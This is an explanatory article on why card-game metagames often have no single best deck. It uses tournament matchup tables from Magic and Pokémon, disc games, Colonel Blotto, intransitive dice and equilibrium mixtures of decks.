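# Cyclic matchups: why a metagame often has no single best deck

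## What does it mean for decks to beat each other in a cycle?

A cyclic matchup arises when strategy A tends to beat strategy B, B tends to beat C, and C tends to beat A. These strategies can't be ranked from best to worst, because each one tends to lose to another in the set. Card games in which players build their own decks provide some of the clearest examples, because they offer many strategies at once and their tournaments leave long records of which strategy beat which. Tournament players consider these cycles when choosing a deck, and designers consider them when adjusting cards to keep one strategy from crowding out the rest. Biologists see the same pattern among competing organisms, and developers of game-playing programs encounter it when a program learns to beat its latest opponent but starts losing to an older one.

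### Decks, matchups and the field

In a constructed-deck card game, each player builds a deck before the event from a large pool of published cards, then plays it against the other players' decks. Under the rules in Wizards of the Coast's *Standard*, a deck for the most played constructed format of Magic: The Gathering has at least 60 cards from recent sets, with no more than four copies of any card except basic lands, which provide the mana to play other cards. The Pokémon Trading Card Game also uses 60-card decks and, according to the player guide JustInBasil's *Limits*, allows up to four cards with the same name, with one exception. Under The Pokémon Company's *Pokémon Trading Card Game Rules*, a player wins by taking all of their Prize cards, leaving the opponent with no Pokémon in play, or leaving the opponent with no card to draw at the start of a turn. Hearthstone, a digital game,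 uses 30-card decks. In all three games, players draw from a shuffled deck, so the same two decks can meet ten times and split the wins.

The number of legal decks is astronomical, but players bring only a few dozen kinds to any one event. Builders tend to choose the same core of cards because those cards work well together. Most tournament decks run four copies of each important card so that they turn up more often, as MTG Wiki notes, and players copy successful lists from one another online. As a result, decks fall into archetypes, families that share a core of cards and a plan for winning. Players name archetypes after a key card or two (Dragapult Dusknoir) or after colours and style (Mono-Red Aggro, where "aggro" means a plan to win fast), and usually call the whole family a "deck".

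Two lists of the same archetype can perform differently against the same opposing deck. In *Best-Of-One Standard Matchup Analysis*, notes written before a large tournament, the professional Magic player Elenbogen describes a control deck with room for five cards that sweep away creatures. Most players ran three copies of one such card and two of another, but they could also run four and one. The four-one version did better against decks with large creatures and worse against fast decks with small ones. Any figure for "deck A against deck B" therefore averages over many lists, and over many players of differing skill.

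A matchup is a pair of decks and the chance that one beats the other. If deck A wins 58% of its matches against deck B, players say that A "beats" B. A is the favourite, with an edge of 8 percentage points over an even 50%. When two players bring the same deck, they play a mirror match. The deck's win rate in a mirror match is 50% however strong it is, because one copy wins whenever the other loses.

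The field is the mix of opposing decks that a player meets, and a deck's share is the fraction of the field it makes up. Players often use "metagame" to mean only the field, or "what everyone else is playing", as MTG Wiki's *Metagame* puts it. *Evolving the Hearthstone Meta* (de Mesentier Silva, Fontaine and colleagues, 2019) uses the word more precisely to mean the available decks, how popular each is, and how often each beats the others.

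A matchup table holds the last of those items. It lists every deck down the side and again across the top, and each cell gives the row deck's win rate against the column deck. To get a deck's expected win rate against a field, go along its row, multiply each cell by the share of the deck in that column, and add up the products. De Mesentier Silva and colleagues write this as

Wᵢ = Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ × P(j)

where Wᵢⱼ is the win rate of deck i against deck j and P(j) is the share of deck j. The sum includes the mirror match.

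### Transitive sets and cycles

A set of decks is transitive if, whenever A beats B and B beats C, A also beats C. The decks can then be ranked in a single order, with each one beating everything below it. If the rule fails anywhere, the set is intransitive. In *Intransitivity in Theory and in the Real World*, Klimenko (2015) writes a trio that breaks the rule as A ≺ B ≺ C ≺ A, where A ≺ B means that B beats A. A cycle is any closed chain in which each deck beats the one before it and the first beats the last. The shortest cycle has three decks, since two decks cannot each be the favourite against the other.

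In rock-paper-scissors, the pure case of a cycle, rock always beats scissors, scissors always beat paper, and paper always beats rock. Its matchup table contains only 0%, 50% and 100%. The three choices are symmetrical, so each one's result depends only on what the other player picks.

Decks form a cycle when each is favoured against the next and the last is favoured against the first. Frank Karsten's July 2026 *Metagame Mentor*, a weekly column on Magic's official tournament site, rated Dimir Excruciator the favourite against Izzet Spellementals, Spellementals the favourite against Selesnya Offense, and Selesnya Offense the favourite against Izzet Prowess. Those four decks could still be ranked from strongest to weakest, but they would form a cycle if Izzet Prowess beat Dimir Excruciator. Elenbogen described a complete cycle in his notes, with Mono-White Aggro strong against Mono-Blue Aggro,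 Mono-Blue strong against Golgari Midrange (a slower deck of green and black creatures), and Golgari strong against Mono-White.

### A cycle in Pokémon tournament results

Notes like Elenbogen's are one player's judgement, but cycles also appear in tournament results. *From Rules to Nash Equilibria* (Ramos and Soria, 2026) includes a matchup table of 14 leading decks, based on Pokémon tournaments of at least 50 players between 29 January and 19 February 2026. In that table, Charizard Noctowl beats Gardevoir, Gardevoir beats Dragapult Dusknoir, and Dragapult Dusknoir beats Charizard Noctowl.

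Ties affect how to read the size of a deck's edge in a Pokémon matchup. Ramos and Soria count a tie as a third of a win for each player, following the tournaments' scoring of three points for a win and one for a tie. Each tie therefore adds only two thirds of a win in total, so the two sides of a matchup with ties add up to less than 100%. Charizard's cell against Gardevoir is 55.8% and Gardevoir's cell against Charizard is 39.4%, for a total of 95.2%. The missing 4.8 points are a third of the tie rate, so about one match in seven between these decks was a tie.

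Averaging each cell with 100 minus its mirror cell removes the effect. Charizard has 55.8% against Gardevoir, and Gardevoir's 39.4% against Charizard gives Charizard 100 − 39.4 = 60.6%. The average is 58.2%, the same as counting every tie as half a win. The same calculation gives Gardevoir 64.2% against Dragapult (from 62.7% and Dragapult's 34.3%) and Dragapult 65.9% against Charizard (from 64.1% and Charizard's 32.4%).

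| Win rate of row deck (%) | against Charizard | against Gardevoir | against Dragapult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charizard Noctowl | 50 | 58.2 | 34.1 |
| Gardevoir | 41.8 | 50 | 64.2 |
| Dragapult Dusknoir | 65.9 | 35.8 | 50 |

The pattern is like rock-paper-scissors, but the wins are far from certain. Charizard's matchup against Dragapult is the worst in the cycle, and the Charizard player still wins about one match in three.

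When one deck "beats" another in a card game, it is more likely to win, but those odds only show over many matches. Suppose three friends each bring one of these decks and every pair plays once, ignoring ties. All three favourites win only about a quarter of the time (0.582 × 0.642 × 0.659 ≈ 0.25), whereas rock, paper and scissors would form the cycle every time. About one time in twenty, all three underdogs win, forming a cycle in the opposite direction. In the remaining 70% of cases, one deck wins both of its matches and looks like the best of the three that evening.

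### Three meanings of "best deck"

Arguments about whether a game has a best deck often go nowhere because the people arguing mean different things by it.

In the strictest sense, the best deck is an unbeaten one, with a win rate of at least 50% against every other deck, however often each is played. Charizard, Gardevoir and Dragapult all fail this test because each loses to one of the others, but a fourth deck might beat all three. Mega Absol Box comes close. After the averaging step, it is unbeaten among the six most played decks in Ramos and Soria's data, though only just (50.2% against Charizard). But Raging Bolt Ogerpon, a less common deck, beats it 67.3% of the time, and none of the 14 decks is unbeaten against all the rest. When no deck is unbeaten, game theorists look for an equilibrium mixture, a random choice among several decks that no single deck beats on average.

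But a player with a tournament on Saturday usually wants the deck with the highest win rate against the current field. Elenbogen explains this sense of "best" with an imaginary computer program that averages each deck's matchups against every other deck, weighted by how popular each opposing deck is expected to be. In his view, the deck with the highest average "simply is the best deck" for that weekend, and talk of a deck's raw power or consistency is an indirect way of estimating the same number.

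The best deck in this sense can change while every matchup stays the same. For example, the three Pokémon decks with the win rates above could make up three hypothetical fields, each with a different deck at a 60% share and the other two at 20% each. When Dragapult has the 60% share, Gardevoir's expected win rate is 0.6 × 64.2 + 0.2 × 50 + 0.2 × 41.8, or 56.9%. The other figures are calculated the same way.

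| Expected win rate (%) | 60% Dragapult | 60% Gardevoir | 60% Charizard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charizard Noctowl | 42.1 | **51.7** | 48.5 |
| Gardevoir | **56.9** | 51.2 | 47.9 |
| Dragapult Dusknoir | 50.3 | 44.7 | **56.7** |

Gardevoir is the right choice when Dragapult is common, Dragapult when Charizard is common, and Charizard when Gardevoir is common. In the last case, Charizard leads by only half a point, because its edge over Gardevoir is the smallest in the cycle and each Dragapult player hurts it nearly twice as much as each Gardevoir player helps it.

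Klimenko proves that some reversal of this kind must exist wherever there is a cycle, and fields made up of a single deck are enough to show it. Against only Gardevoir, Charizard (58.2%) ranks above Gardevoir (50%). Against only Dragapult, Gardevoir (64.2%) ranks far above Charizard (34.1%). Two decks can also swap places in a transitive set, so a best choice that keeps changing does not prove that there is a cycle. For example, a deck that beats every other deck by a little can fall behind one that loses to it narrowly but beats the weak decks by a wide margin, if enough people bring weak decks.

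Real metagame shares can change as much as the invented ones. Karsten's February 2026 *Metagame Mentor* tracked decks that play the Magic card Badgermole Cub. They made up 45% of the field at one Pro Tour, the game's main professional event, then 15% at the South American championship a few weeks later, and 40% at an event the weekend after that. Izzet Spellementals had an extremely high win rate against these decks at the Pro Tour and did less well against everything else. Karsten called it an excellent choice for a field full of one popular Cub deck, but warned that it might struggle against decks like Izzet Lessons.

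Often, though, people use "the best deck" to mean the most played one. In the Pokémon data, that is Dragapult Dusknoir, which makes up 15.5% of entries but has an expected win rate of only 46.7% against the 14-deck field. Grimmsnarl Froslass, with 5.1% of entries, has the highest expected win rate at 52.7%. People choose decks for reasons besides win rate, such as knowing a deck well or already owning the cards.

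According to Karsten's *Metagame Mentor*, the most popular deck at the Magic World Championship in November 2026 was Boros Pixie, whose 24 players won 55.9% of their 118 matches. Several decks had higher win rates, but the top four had only one to three players each, and Izzet Mission, the new champion's deck, won 80% of just 15 matches. There is somewhat stronger evidence that Selesnya Michelangelo did better than Boros Pixie, since its nine players won 59.2% of their 49 matches, though that is also a small sample. Selesnya Landfall, with 19 players, won 30 matches and lost 41.

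Some published rankings mix popularity with results. For his July table, Karsten gave each deck list points equal to its match wins minus its losses, counting negative totals as zero, and reported each archetype's share of all the points. Izzet Prowess led with 21.1%. A deck can top such a table because its players win often or because many people play it, and Karsten cautioned that the leading decks do not necessarily offer the best chance of winning a tournament.

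## How do the rules of a game produce cyclic matchups?

A game cannot have cycles if a single number measures each deck's strength and the deck with the higher number is always the favourite. If A is favoured over B and B over C, then A's number is higher than B's and B's is higher than C's. A's number is therefore higher than C's, so A is favoured over C. In a longer chain, the number falls at every step, so the last deck cannot be favoured over the first.

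Most rating systems assume a game of this kind. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, write the chance that A beats B under the Elo system, which chess uses, as

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(r(A) − r(B))))

where r is a player's rating and α is a positive constant. Equal ratings give 50%, and the chance rises with the difference.

Under this formula, odds multiply along a chain, so we can easily test it on the Pokémon cycle from early 2026. Charizard Noctowl won 58.2% against Gardevoir (odds of 1.39 to 1), and Gardevoir won 64.2% against Dragapult Dusknoir (1.79 to 1). Any ratings that fit both results give Charizard odds of about 2.5 to 1 against Dragapult, a win rate of 71%, but its actual win rate was 34.1%.

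A cycle needs rules that make a deck's strength depend on the deck it faces. Card games have several such rules, and they usually operate at the same time.

### Trade-offs between two traits

The simplest departure is to give each deck two numbers. Balduzzi and colleagues describe a game of this kind called the disc game, in which each strategy is a point (u₁, u₂) inside a circle. The payoff of strategy u against strategy v is

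u₁·v₂ − u₂·v₁

A positive payoff means that u is the favourite, and swapping the two strategies flips the sign.

For card decks, the first number could be speed and the second late-game power. The payoff is then my speed times your late-game power, minus my late-game power times your speed. Speed helps against an opponent who relies on a long game, while late-game power hurts against a fast opponent because cards meant for late turns sit unplayed in the hand.

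Giving each deck two numbers does not guarantee a cycle. If both are positive for every deck, the favourite is always the deck with the higher ratio of speed to late-game power, so the decks can be ranked by that ratio alone. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) gives a special case in which every strategy has the same first number, which turns the disc game into an Elo game.

The result changes when zero stands for the average deck, so that a slow deck has negative speed. *Principal Trade-off Analysis* (Strang, Sewell and colleagues, 2022) explains that a closed loop of strategies forms a cycle when it goes around the zero point, and that a group of strategies lying entirely to one side of that point can be ranked.

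The table below places aggro, midrange and control decks in two ways. Control decks try to survive and win late, and midrange decks fall between aggro and control. Each pair of numbers gives a deck's speed and late-game power relative to the average.

| | Midrange below average in both | Midrange above average in both |
|---|---|---|
| Aggro | (2, −1) | (1, −2) |
| Midrange | (−1, −1) | (1, 1) |
| Control | (−1, 2) | (−2, 1) |
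| Who beats whom | aggro beats control, control beats midrange, midrange beats aggro | aggro beats midrange, midrange beats control, control beats aggro |

In the middle column, aggro's payoff against control is 2 × 2 − (−1) × (−1) = 3. Every other favourite in the table also has a payoff of 3. If one unit of payoff is worth two percentage points, each favourite wins 56% of the time.

The cycles in the two columns run in opposite directions, which may be why players disagree about this triangle. Many say that aggro kills control before it gets going, control outlasts midrange, and midrange's bigger creatures stop aggro. Others say that control sweeps away aggro's small creatures, midrange beats control, and aggro beats midrange. In the disc game, either group can be right, depending on whether the current midrange decks are good or poor compromises.

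The labels are also too coarse to settle the argument. In Elenbogen's cycle, Golgari Midrange beat one aggro deck, Mono-White, and lost to another, Mono-Blue.

Speed alone can also produce the first of these cycles. Suppose a slightly slower deck beats a faster one because its creatures are bigger, but a much slower deck loses before it can play its big creatures. Each deck is still described by one number, its speed, but the chance of winning no longer rises steadily with the difference in speed, so the one-number argument fails.

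The traits in a trade-off can be habits of play as well as properties of cards. Strang and colleagues studied Kuhn poker, which has a three-card deck, one card per player and a single round of betting. A player who often bluffs loses to one who assumes that every bet is a bluff, who in turn loses to one who bets honestly. The researchers trained a neural network to play near the equilibrium, sampled many players with slightly different habits around it, and broke the table of results into a sum of disc games. The largest accounted for 49% of the pattern and the next for 30%, and each was a four-way cycle of bluffing and calling habits. A real matchup table may likewise need several disc games, because its decks trade off more than two things.

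### A fixed number of slots

A 60-card deck has limited room, so deck builders must choose what it will be good at. Game theorists study this kind of choice with the game Colonel Blotto, in which two commanders secretly divide equal armies among several fronts. The larger force takes each front, and whoever takes more fronts wins.

With six units and three fronts, three simple plans form a cycle:

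- (3, 3, 0) beats (2, 2, 2) by winning the first two fronts.
- (2, 2, 2) beats (4, 1, 1) by winning the last two.
- (4, 1, 1) beats (3, 3, 0) by winning the first and the third.

The last result depends on how the plans line up. If the zero in (3, 3, 0) is opposite the four, (4, 1, 1) wins only that front and loses the battle. *Non-symmetric discrete Colonel Blotto game* (2025) discusses a version called Colonel Lotto, in which players choose only the sizes of their groups, not where to send them. If the order is random, (4, 1, 1) beats (3, 3, 0) two times in three. The other two results hold in any order, so the cycle remains, but one matchup is less one-sided than the other two.

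Strang and colleagues give a recipe for beating almost any plan, which they sum up as "lose big, win small". The player copies the opponent's plan, but takes all the units off its strongest front and spreads them evenly over the others. Against (2, 2, 2), this produces (0, 3, 3), which loses one front and wins two. The recipe fails only when there are one or two fronts, or exactly one unit for each front. In every other case, each plan loses to some other plan.

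They also ran their analysis on a version with 75 units and three fronts, which allows 2,926 plans. Although the method used only the results of the battles, the leading pattern included the same triangle as above. A plan like (38, 37, 0) beats (25, 25, 25), which beats (70, 0, 5), which beats (38, 37, 0). Two other patterns, equally important, were cycles among plans of the same shape. For example, (0, 50, 25) beats (50, 25, 0), which beats (25, 0, 50), which beats (0, 50, 25). None of these three plans divides the army better than the others, since they differ only in which front gets which share.

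Blotto plans can beat one another in a cycle, even though all the armies are the same size, because the game counts how many fronts each side wins and ignores the margins. A front won by one unit counts as much as a front won by fifty. Klimenko makes the general point that when the criteria for a choice share a common unit, their scores can be added up, and the total ranks the options. If Blotto players scored their total troops, every plan would tie.

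Card slots are limited in a similar way. Each of Elenbogen's five sweepers, cards that clear away small creatures, takes a slot that could have gone to a card for a slow opponent. Magic players face the choice again with their sideboard, a set of up to 15 extra cards that they can swap in between the games of a match. If a player fills most of it with answers to the most popular deck, a less popular deck can become the bad matchup. The Pokémon card game has no sideboard, as Ramos and Soria note, so its players have to fit all their answers into the main 60 cards.

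The comparison with Blotto isn't exact, because a troop can only fight on one front, while a good removal spell or a card that draws more cards is useful against many decks. The more of these flexible cards a game has, the less a deck should have to give up against one opponent to do better against another, and a deck with enough of them might have no bad matchups.

### Chance alone

Cycles can also appear when nobody makes any choices during the game. Take three dice, each with its numbers repeated on two faces:

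- Die A: 2, 2, 4, 4, 9, 9
- Die B: 1, 1, 6, 6, 8, 8
- Die C: 3, 3, 5, 5, 7, 7

Two players each roll a die, and the higher number wins. Because every number appears twice, A against B has nine equally likely results:

| Winner | B rolls 1 | B rolls 6 | B rolls 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rolls 2 | A | B | B |
| A rolls 4 | A | B | B |
| A rolls 9 | A | A | A |

A beats B in five of the nine cases, or 55.6%. B beats C and C beats A at the same rate. All three dice have an average roll of 5, so judging by averages alone, every matchup would look even.

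Klimenko calls dice games like this potentially intransitive because the rule "the higher number wins" doesn't specify a cycle, and many sets of dice have none. In rock-paper-scissors, the rules themselves specify the cycle.

Shuffled decks resemble these dice. A deck like die A has an explosive draw one game in three and a mediocre one otherwise, while a deck like die C draws consistently. A slightly better draw wins the game just as a far better one does, so one deck can be favoured over another even when their draws are equally strong on average.

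The cycle can disappear if each player rolls more than once and adds up the results. With two rolls each, B now beats A in 44 of the 81 possible outcomes. B also beats C, and C beats A, each with 39 wins, 38 losses and 4 ties. B is therefore the best die, followed by C and then A. A best-of-three match of single rolls keeps the cycle and raises each favourite's chance of winning from 55.6% to 58.3%. So changing how many random draws a game depends on might remove or even reverse a favourite's advantage, while playing more games per match increases it.

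Chance alone can produce only moderately lopsided cycles. No three dice, even with weighted faces, can each beat the next more than about 61.8% of the time. If three decks formed a cycle in which every favourite won 65% of the time, luck of the draw could not be the whole explanation.

### Rules that write the counter in

Some rules specify which strategy beats which. In the Pokémon games, every Pokémon has a type, such as Fire or Water, and many types are weak to another type. In the card game, a Pokémon usually takes double damage from attacks of the type it is weak to.

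Ramos and Soria tested whether such rules show up in tournament results. They gave each of their 14 archetypes an attack type, based on its main attacker, and a defence type, based on the Pokémon that usually takes the hits. Three decks counted as Dark attackers (Grimmsnarl, Mega Absol and N's Zoroark) and five as Psychic defenders, which are weak to Dark. The Dark attackers had win rates above 50% in 13 of the 15 pairings. Both exceptions involved N's Zoroark.

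Across all the pairings where the rules predicted a favourite, the prediction was right in 15 of 18, or 83.3%. Some decks use Pokémon of several types, and when Ramos and Soria tried every reasonable way of reclassifying them, the share ranged from 70.6% to 87.5%. Coin flips would match 15 or more of the 18 pairings about four times in a thousand. (Ramos and Soria give a figure below one in a thousand.)

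This evidence is weaker than it looks because the 18 pairings share decks, so they are not 18 separate tests. Grimmsnarl and Mega Absol also have the two highest expected win rates in the table, so they would probably beat most of the Psychic decks even without a type advantage. N's Zoroark is a fairer test because its expected win rate is below average, at 46.9%, and it still won three of its five pairings. Ramos and Soria also assigned the types by their own judgement rather than from the card data, so a deck they class as Psychic may not have a Dark weakness printed on its main Pokémon.

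A weakness produces a cycle only if it is part of a chain of weaknesses that leads back to the starting deck. None of the three decks in the Charizard, Gardevoir and Dragapult cycle is classified as a Dark attacker, so the Dark weakness does not explain that cycle.

The Pokémon video games, where Water beats Fire, Fire beats Grass and Grass beats Water, provide clearer evidence. Strang and colleagues analysed battle results for 735 Pokémon, excluding 65 "legendary" ones, without giving their method any information about types. Types formed visible clusters in one of the leading disc games, and the Water, Fire and Grass clusters surrounded the zero point, as a cycle requires. But the most important disc game was a ranking with no cycle, even though Pokémon's designers built in a chart of counters. Its points lay along a curve to one side of zero, and a Pokémon's place on the curve closely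 followed its speed.

### What keeps cycles in check

Cebra and Strang (2022), in *Similarity Suppresses Cyclicity*, point out that most possible systems of competitors contain cycles, while most real ones are mainly hierarchical. Their proposed explanation, which does not depend on the particular game, is that competitors similar to each other tend to form a ranking.

Suppose one competitor's advantage over another is a smooth function of both competitors' traits. Among competitors with nearly the same traits, that function is almost linear. A linear advantage is always a difference between two ratings, so it cannot produce a cycle. The rest of the advantage comes mostly from interactions between different traits, such as one competitor's speed and the other's late-game power. This cyclic part multiplies two small differences, so it shrinks faster than the rating part as the competitors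 become more alike. If the spread of traits halves, the squared size of the rating part falls to a quarter and that of the cyclic part to a sixteenth.

The disc game shows this on a small scale. We can centre the aggro, midrange and control decks from the middle column of the earlier table on the point (1, 1) instead of zero, then multiply their distances from that point by a spread s. When s is small, the three decks are similar.

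| Spread | Aggro against control | Control against midrange | Midrange against aggro |
|---|---|---|---|
| s = 2 | +24 | +6 | +6 |
| s = 1 | +9 | 0 | 0 |
| s = ½ | +3.75 | −0.75 | −0.75 |

The decks form a cycle at a spread of 2. At a spread of ½, they form a plain ranking, in which aggro beats both midrange and control, and midrange beats control. If the decks stayed centred on zero, they would form a cycle however small the spread.

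One condition of the general result rules out that exception. The advantage function must be smooth, the competitors' traits must bunch closely around one point with few outliers, and there must be a direction at that point in which a small change improves a competitor against its neighbours (a nonzero gradient). Where no small change helps and at least two traits interact, cycles can survive among nearly identical competitors. With only one trait, cycles die out even there. *The Almost Sure Evolution of Hierarchy Among Similar Competitors* (Cebra and Strang, 2024) strengthens the result by showing that, under similar conditions, the chance that the competitors form a complete hierarchy, with no cycles, approaches 100% as they become more alike.

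The 2022 paper also tested the idea in simulations. Competitors played each other, the top tenth reproduced, and their offspring had slightly altered traits. In randomly generated games with four traits, the population bunched together and its cycles quickly vanished. Cycles persisted in a version of the game of Chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and both their payoffs drop sharply if neither swerves. About a tenth of the competition stayed cyclic, and about half did when the offspring varied more.

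Card games probably meet these conditions only in part. Two lists of one archetype that differ by a few cards are similar, so a ranking among them is plausible. Different archetypes share few cards and have different game plans, so the result gives little reason to expect a ranking across archetypes. Smoothness is also doubtful, because a single card can reverse a matchup. Once players have tuned their lists until no small change helps, they may have reached the kind of point where cycles can survive.

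The result also applies only to the competitors in use. The game itself can still have cycles, and long games provably contain enormous ones. Players who all copy the same few lists can therefore see a clear ranking until someone brings a deck unlike any of them.

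## When is one deck best, and what replaces it when none is?

Players choose their decks before play begins, and that choice is itself a game. If a deck has no losing matchups, a player can safely bring it every time. If every deck has a losing matchup, choosing at random from a mixture of decks can still be safe.

### Deck choice as a game

In the simplest version, two players pick decks without knowing each other's choice, and each player's payoff is their deck's edge in the matchup. A Charizard Noctowl player who meets Gardevoir gets +8.2, and the Gardevoir player gets −8.2. The game is zero-sum because the two payoffs cancel. It is also symmetric, because both players choose from the same decks and a mirror match pays zero. Brandl (2016), in *The Distribution of Optimal Strategies in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, calls a strategy optimal if its expected payoff is at least zero whatever the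 opponent does, which for decks means winning at least half the time.

A single deck gives this guarantee exactly when no other deck beats it. If another deck does, an opponent who expects the first deck can bring the one that beats it. If none does, its edge is zero or better in every matchup, so its average edge against any field is also zero or better.

A deck with no losing matchups isn't always the best choice. Star City Games' *How Do Metagames Work And How Can You Solve Them?* describes a hypothetical metagame of four Magic decks. Slide beats R/G, R/G beats Tog, and Tog beats Slide, each 70% of the time, while U/G wins exactly half its matches against all three. Opponents can't exploit a U/G player, but U/G wins only half its matches in any field. Whenever the other three decks are not equally common, at least one of them wins more than half.

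When no deck is unbeaten, there is still a mixture of decks that no deck beats on average. This follows from the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann published in 1928. Suppose one player announces a mixture and the other responds to it. By the theorem, in a zero-sum game, a player who announces the best possible mixture can secure the same average result as a player who responds to the opponent's best mixture. In a symmetric game, the responder can always get zero on average by copying the announced mixture. The announcer must therefore be able to secure zero too, even though the opponent knows the mixture's exact probabilities.

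The guarantee applies before the random draw. A player who draws Charizard and then faces Dragapult Dusknoir is still a clear underdog. The mixture's probabilities can also be treated as each deck's share of a whole field. Against that field, no deck has an expected win rate above 50%, and every deck in the mixture has exactly 50%.

### The mixture for three decks

Suppose that A beats B by x, B beats C by y, and C beats A by z. Call their weights in the mixture a, b and c. Their expected payoffs against the mixture are:

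- A: x·b − z·c
- B: y·c − x·a
- C: z·a − y·b

None of these can be above zero, or the mixture would lose to that deck. None can be below zero either, because the mixture's average payoff against itself is zero and all three decks contribute to it. So all three equal zero. The line for A gives b : c = z : x, and the line for B gives a : c = y : x. Together they give

a : b : c = y : z : x

Each deck's weight is proportional to the edge in the matchup between the other two. In the Pokémon cycle, Charizard beats Gardevoir by 8.2, Gardevoir beats Dragapult by 14.2, and Dragapult beats Charizard by 15.85 (before rounding). Charizard's weight is therefore 14.2, Gardevoir's is 15.85 and Dragapult's is 8.2. Dividing each weight by their total, 38.25, gives 37.1% Charizard, 41.4% Gardevoir and 21.4% Dragapult.

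Charizard gains 8.2 × 0.414 ≈ 3.4 points from the Gardevoir share and loses 15.85 × 0.214 ≈ 3.4 points to the Dragapult share, so it breaks even against the mixture. The mixture is safe only against these three decks. Dragapult has zero weight in the equilibrium that Ramos and Soria computed for all 14 decks.

Under this formula, improving a deck's matchup can lower its share of the mixture. If a new list doubled Charizard's edge over Gardevoir to 16.4, Charizard's weight would fall from 37.1% to 30.6%, and Dragapult's would rise from 21.4% to 35.3%. Charizard would beat Gardevoir more often, so the mixture would need more Dragapult to keep Charizard's overall win rate at 50%.

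The invented Magic metagame shows how this could happen. When a new idea raises Tog's win rate against Slide from 70% to 90%, Tog looks like the best deck because it wins 55% against an even field. In the Star City Games example, 70% of players then switch to Tog, and the other three decks have 10% each. Tog's expected win rate drops to 52%, while the unchanged R/G deck reaches 62%. If we leave out U/G, improving Tog moves the equilibrium mixture from a third of each deck to 50% R/G, 25% Tog and 25% Slide, so Tog's share falls.

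The same formula appears in ecology. *Heterogeneous network promotes species coexistence* (Nagatani, Ichinose and Tainaka, 2018) models three species, each of which replaces individuals of the species it beats. Lowering the rate at which rock beats scissors to 0.8, with the other two rates at 1, reduces paper's equilibrium share to 28.6% and raises rock and scissors to 35.7% each.

The formula can help even without exact numbers. CoolStuffInc's *Deck Selection in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Metagame* describes a 2017 Magic cycle. Mardu Vehicles was a heavy favourite against Jeskai Saheeli, Saheeli was an even heavier favourite against B/G Constrictor, and Constrictor was only a slight favourite against Vehicles. Vehicles should therefore have the largest weight and Saheeli the smallest. Vehicles was the most popular deck at the Pro Tour, and the article predicted that far fewer people would play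 Saheeli. Players can arrive at such shares for other reasons, though, and the article attributes Vehicles' popularity to its good matchups across the board.

### How many decks the mixture needs

If the equilibrium mixture is unique, it always contains an odd number of decks. It cannot contain exactly two, because one would be the favourite and a player would do better to drop the other. Brandl traces the observation for larger sets to a 1945 paper by the mathematician Irving Kaplansky.

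*Nash Equilibria of Rock Paper Scissors Variants* (Thananopavarn, 2024) gives a short proof for games in which every matchup is a certain win or loss. With a win scored as 2, a mirror match as 1 and a loss as 0, every deck in the mixture averages exactly 1 against that mixture.

1. Write the weights as whole-number numerators over their lowest common denominator, q.
2. Multiply a deck's average score by q. The result is q itself, and it is also the deck's own numerator plus an even number, because every other matchup scores 0 or 2.
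3. Each numerator is therefore odd if q is odd and even if q is even. They can't all be even, because then a factor of 2 would cancel.
4. So q and all the numerators are odd. The numerators add up to q, and only an odd number of odd numbers can have an odd total.

In these win-or-lose games, the equilibrium is always unique. Brandl notes that Fisher and Ryan proved this in 1992. Laffond, Laslier and Le Breton also proved it in a 1993 paper, whose abstract appears in Electowiki's *Bipartisan set*. They named the support the bipartisan set because the same game can model two parties choosing policies. *On the Structure of Stable Tournament Solutions* (2020) describes it as extending the idea of a Condorcet winner, or unbeaten candidate, from a single option to probabilities over several.

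Real matchups can be almost even, which makes the mixture less stable. Zhou (2026), in *Equilibrium Fluctuations and Exact Ties in Random Matrix Games*, gives a four-strategy example. If one unit of payoff is worth five percentage points, it describes these decks:

- Decks 1 and 2 are even against each other.
- Deck 3 beats deck 1 by 5 points and loses to deck 2 by 10.
- Deck 4 beats deck 2 by 5 points and loses to deck 1 by 10.
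- Decks 3 and 4 are even against each other.

Any split between decks 1 and 2 is safe here if each has at least a third. But if deck 1 gains one point against deck 2, the only safe mixture is 62.5% deck 1, 31.25% deck 2 and 6.25% deck 3. If deck 2 gains the point instead, the only safe mixture is 62.5% deck 2, 31.25% deck 1 and 6.25% deck 4.

Star City Games describes a real season much like this. In Magic's Odyssey Block format, U/G Madness and Mono-Black Control were about even against each other, and for most of the season nobody found a deck that beat one without being seriously bad against the other. The exact deck shares in an equilibrium computed from such results are not very reliable, but the win rate it guarantees is much less sensitive to errors in the matchup table. If every cell of the table is wrong by at most two percentage points, the computed mixture still wins at least 48%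 against every deck.

Some decks never belong in the mixture. Thananopavarn says that in a win-or-lose game, one strategy dominates another if it beats the other and everything the other beats. The dominated strategy always has zero weight. Similarly, Star City Games points out that if a change improves some of a deck's matchups and hurts none, every copy of the deck should include it.

Splitting an archetype into several versions need not change the other decks' shares either. Thananopavarn shows that if we replace one strategy with a set of strategies that all fare the same against the rest, the set keeps the old strategy's weight and divides it according to its own equilibrium. So if Dragapult had three versions that beat one another in an even cycle but had the same matchups against Charizard and Gardevoir, each version would get a third of Dragapult's 21.4%, and the other two decks would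 keep their shares.

### What random matchups would produce

Brandl calculated how large the support would be if matchups were random. Each odd-sized set of decks has the same chance of being the support, 1 in 2^(n−1) for n decks, if two conditions hold. The equilibrium must almost always be unique, and reversing every matchup between one group of decks and all the others must produce an equally likely table. Matchups decided by coin flips meet both conditions, and so do independent edges drawn from a bell curve centred on zero.

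Any odd-sized group of k decks has a set of weights against which all its decks break even, but some of the weights may be negative. If a set of weights and its exact opposite count as the same, there are 2^(k−1) possible sign patterns. Reversing matchups turns any pattern into any other, so all are equally likely. Only the pattern with all signs the same gives a real mixture, so the group has one with a chance of 1 in 2^(k−1). Each of the n − k decks outside the group then has an even chance of losing to that mixture. The chance that the group has a real mixture that beats every outside deck is therefore 1 in 2^(n−1), whatever the size of the group.

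For 14 decks, that produces the following distribution:

| Decks in the support | Chance |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17% |
| 3 | 4.4% |
| 5 | 24.4% |
| 7 | 41.9% |
| 9 | 24.4% |
| 11 | 4.4% |
| 13 | 0.17% |

The optimal mixture typically uses about half the decks. Fisher and Reeves showed this for coin-flip games in 1995, according to *Reinforcement learning from comparisons* (2013). Zhou finds the same proportion, with less variation, in large random games where the two players have different options. With 100 options each, the number in use is typically within about 3.5 of 50, compared with about 5 in Brandl's symmetric games. The weights are also uneven, so in Zhou's games a mixture of about 50 options is only as spread out as an even mixture of about 32.

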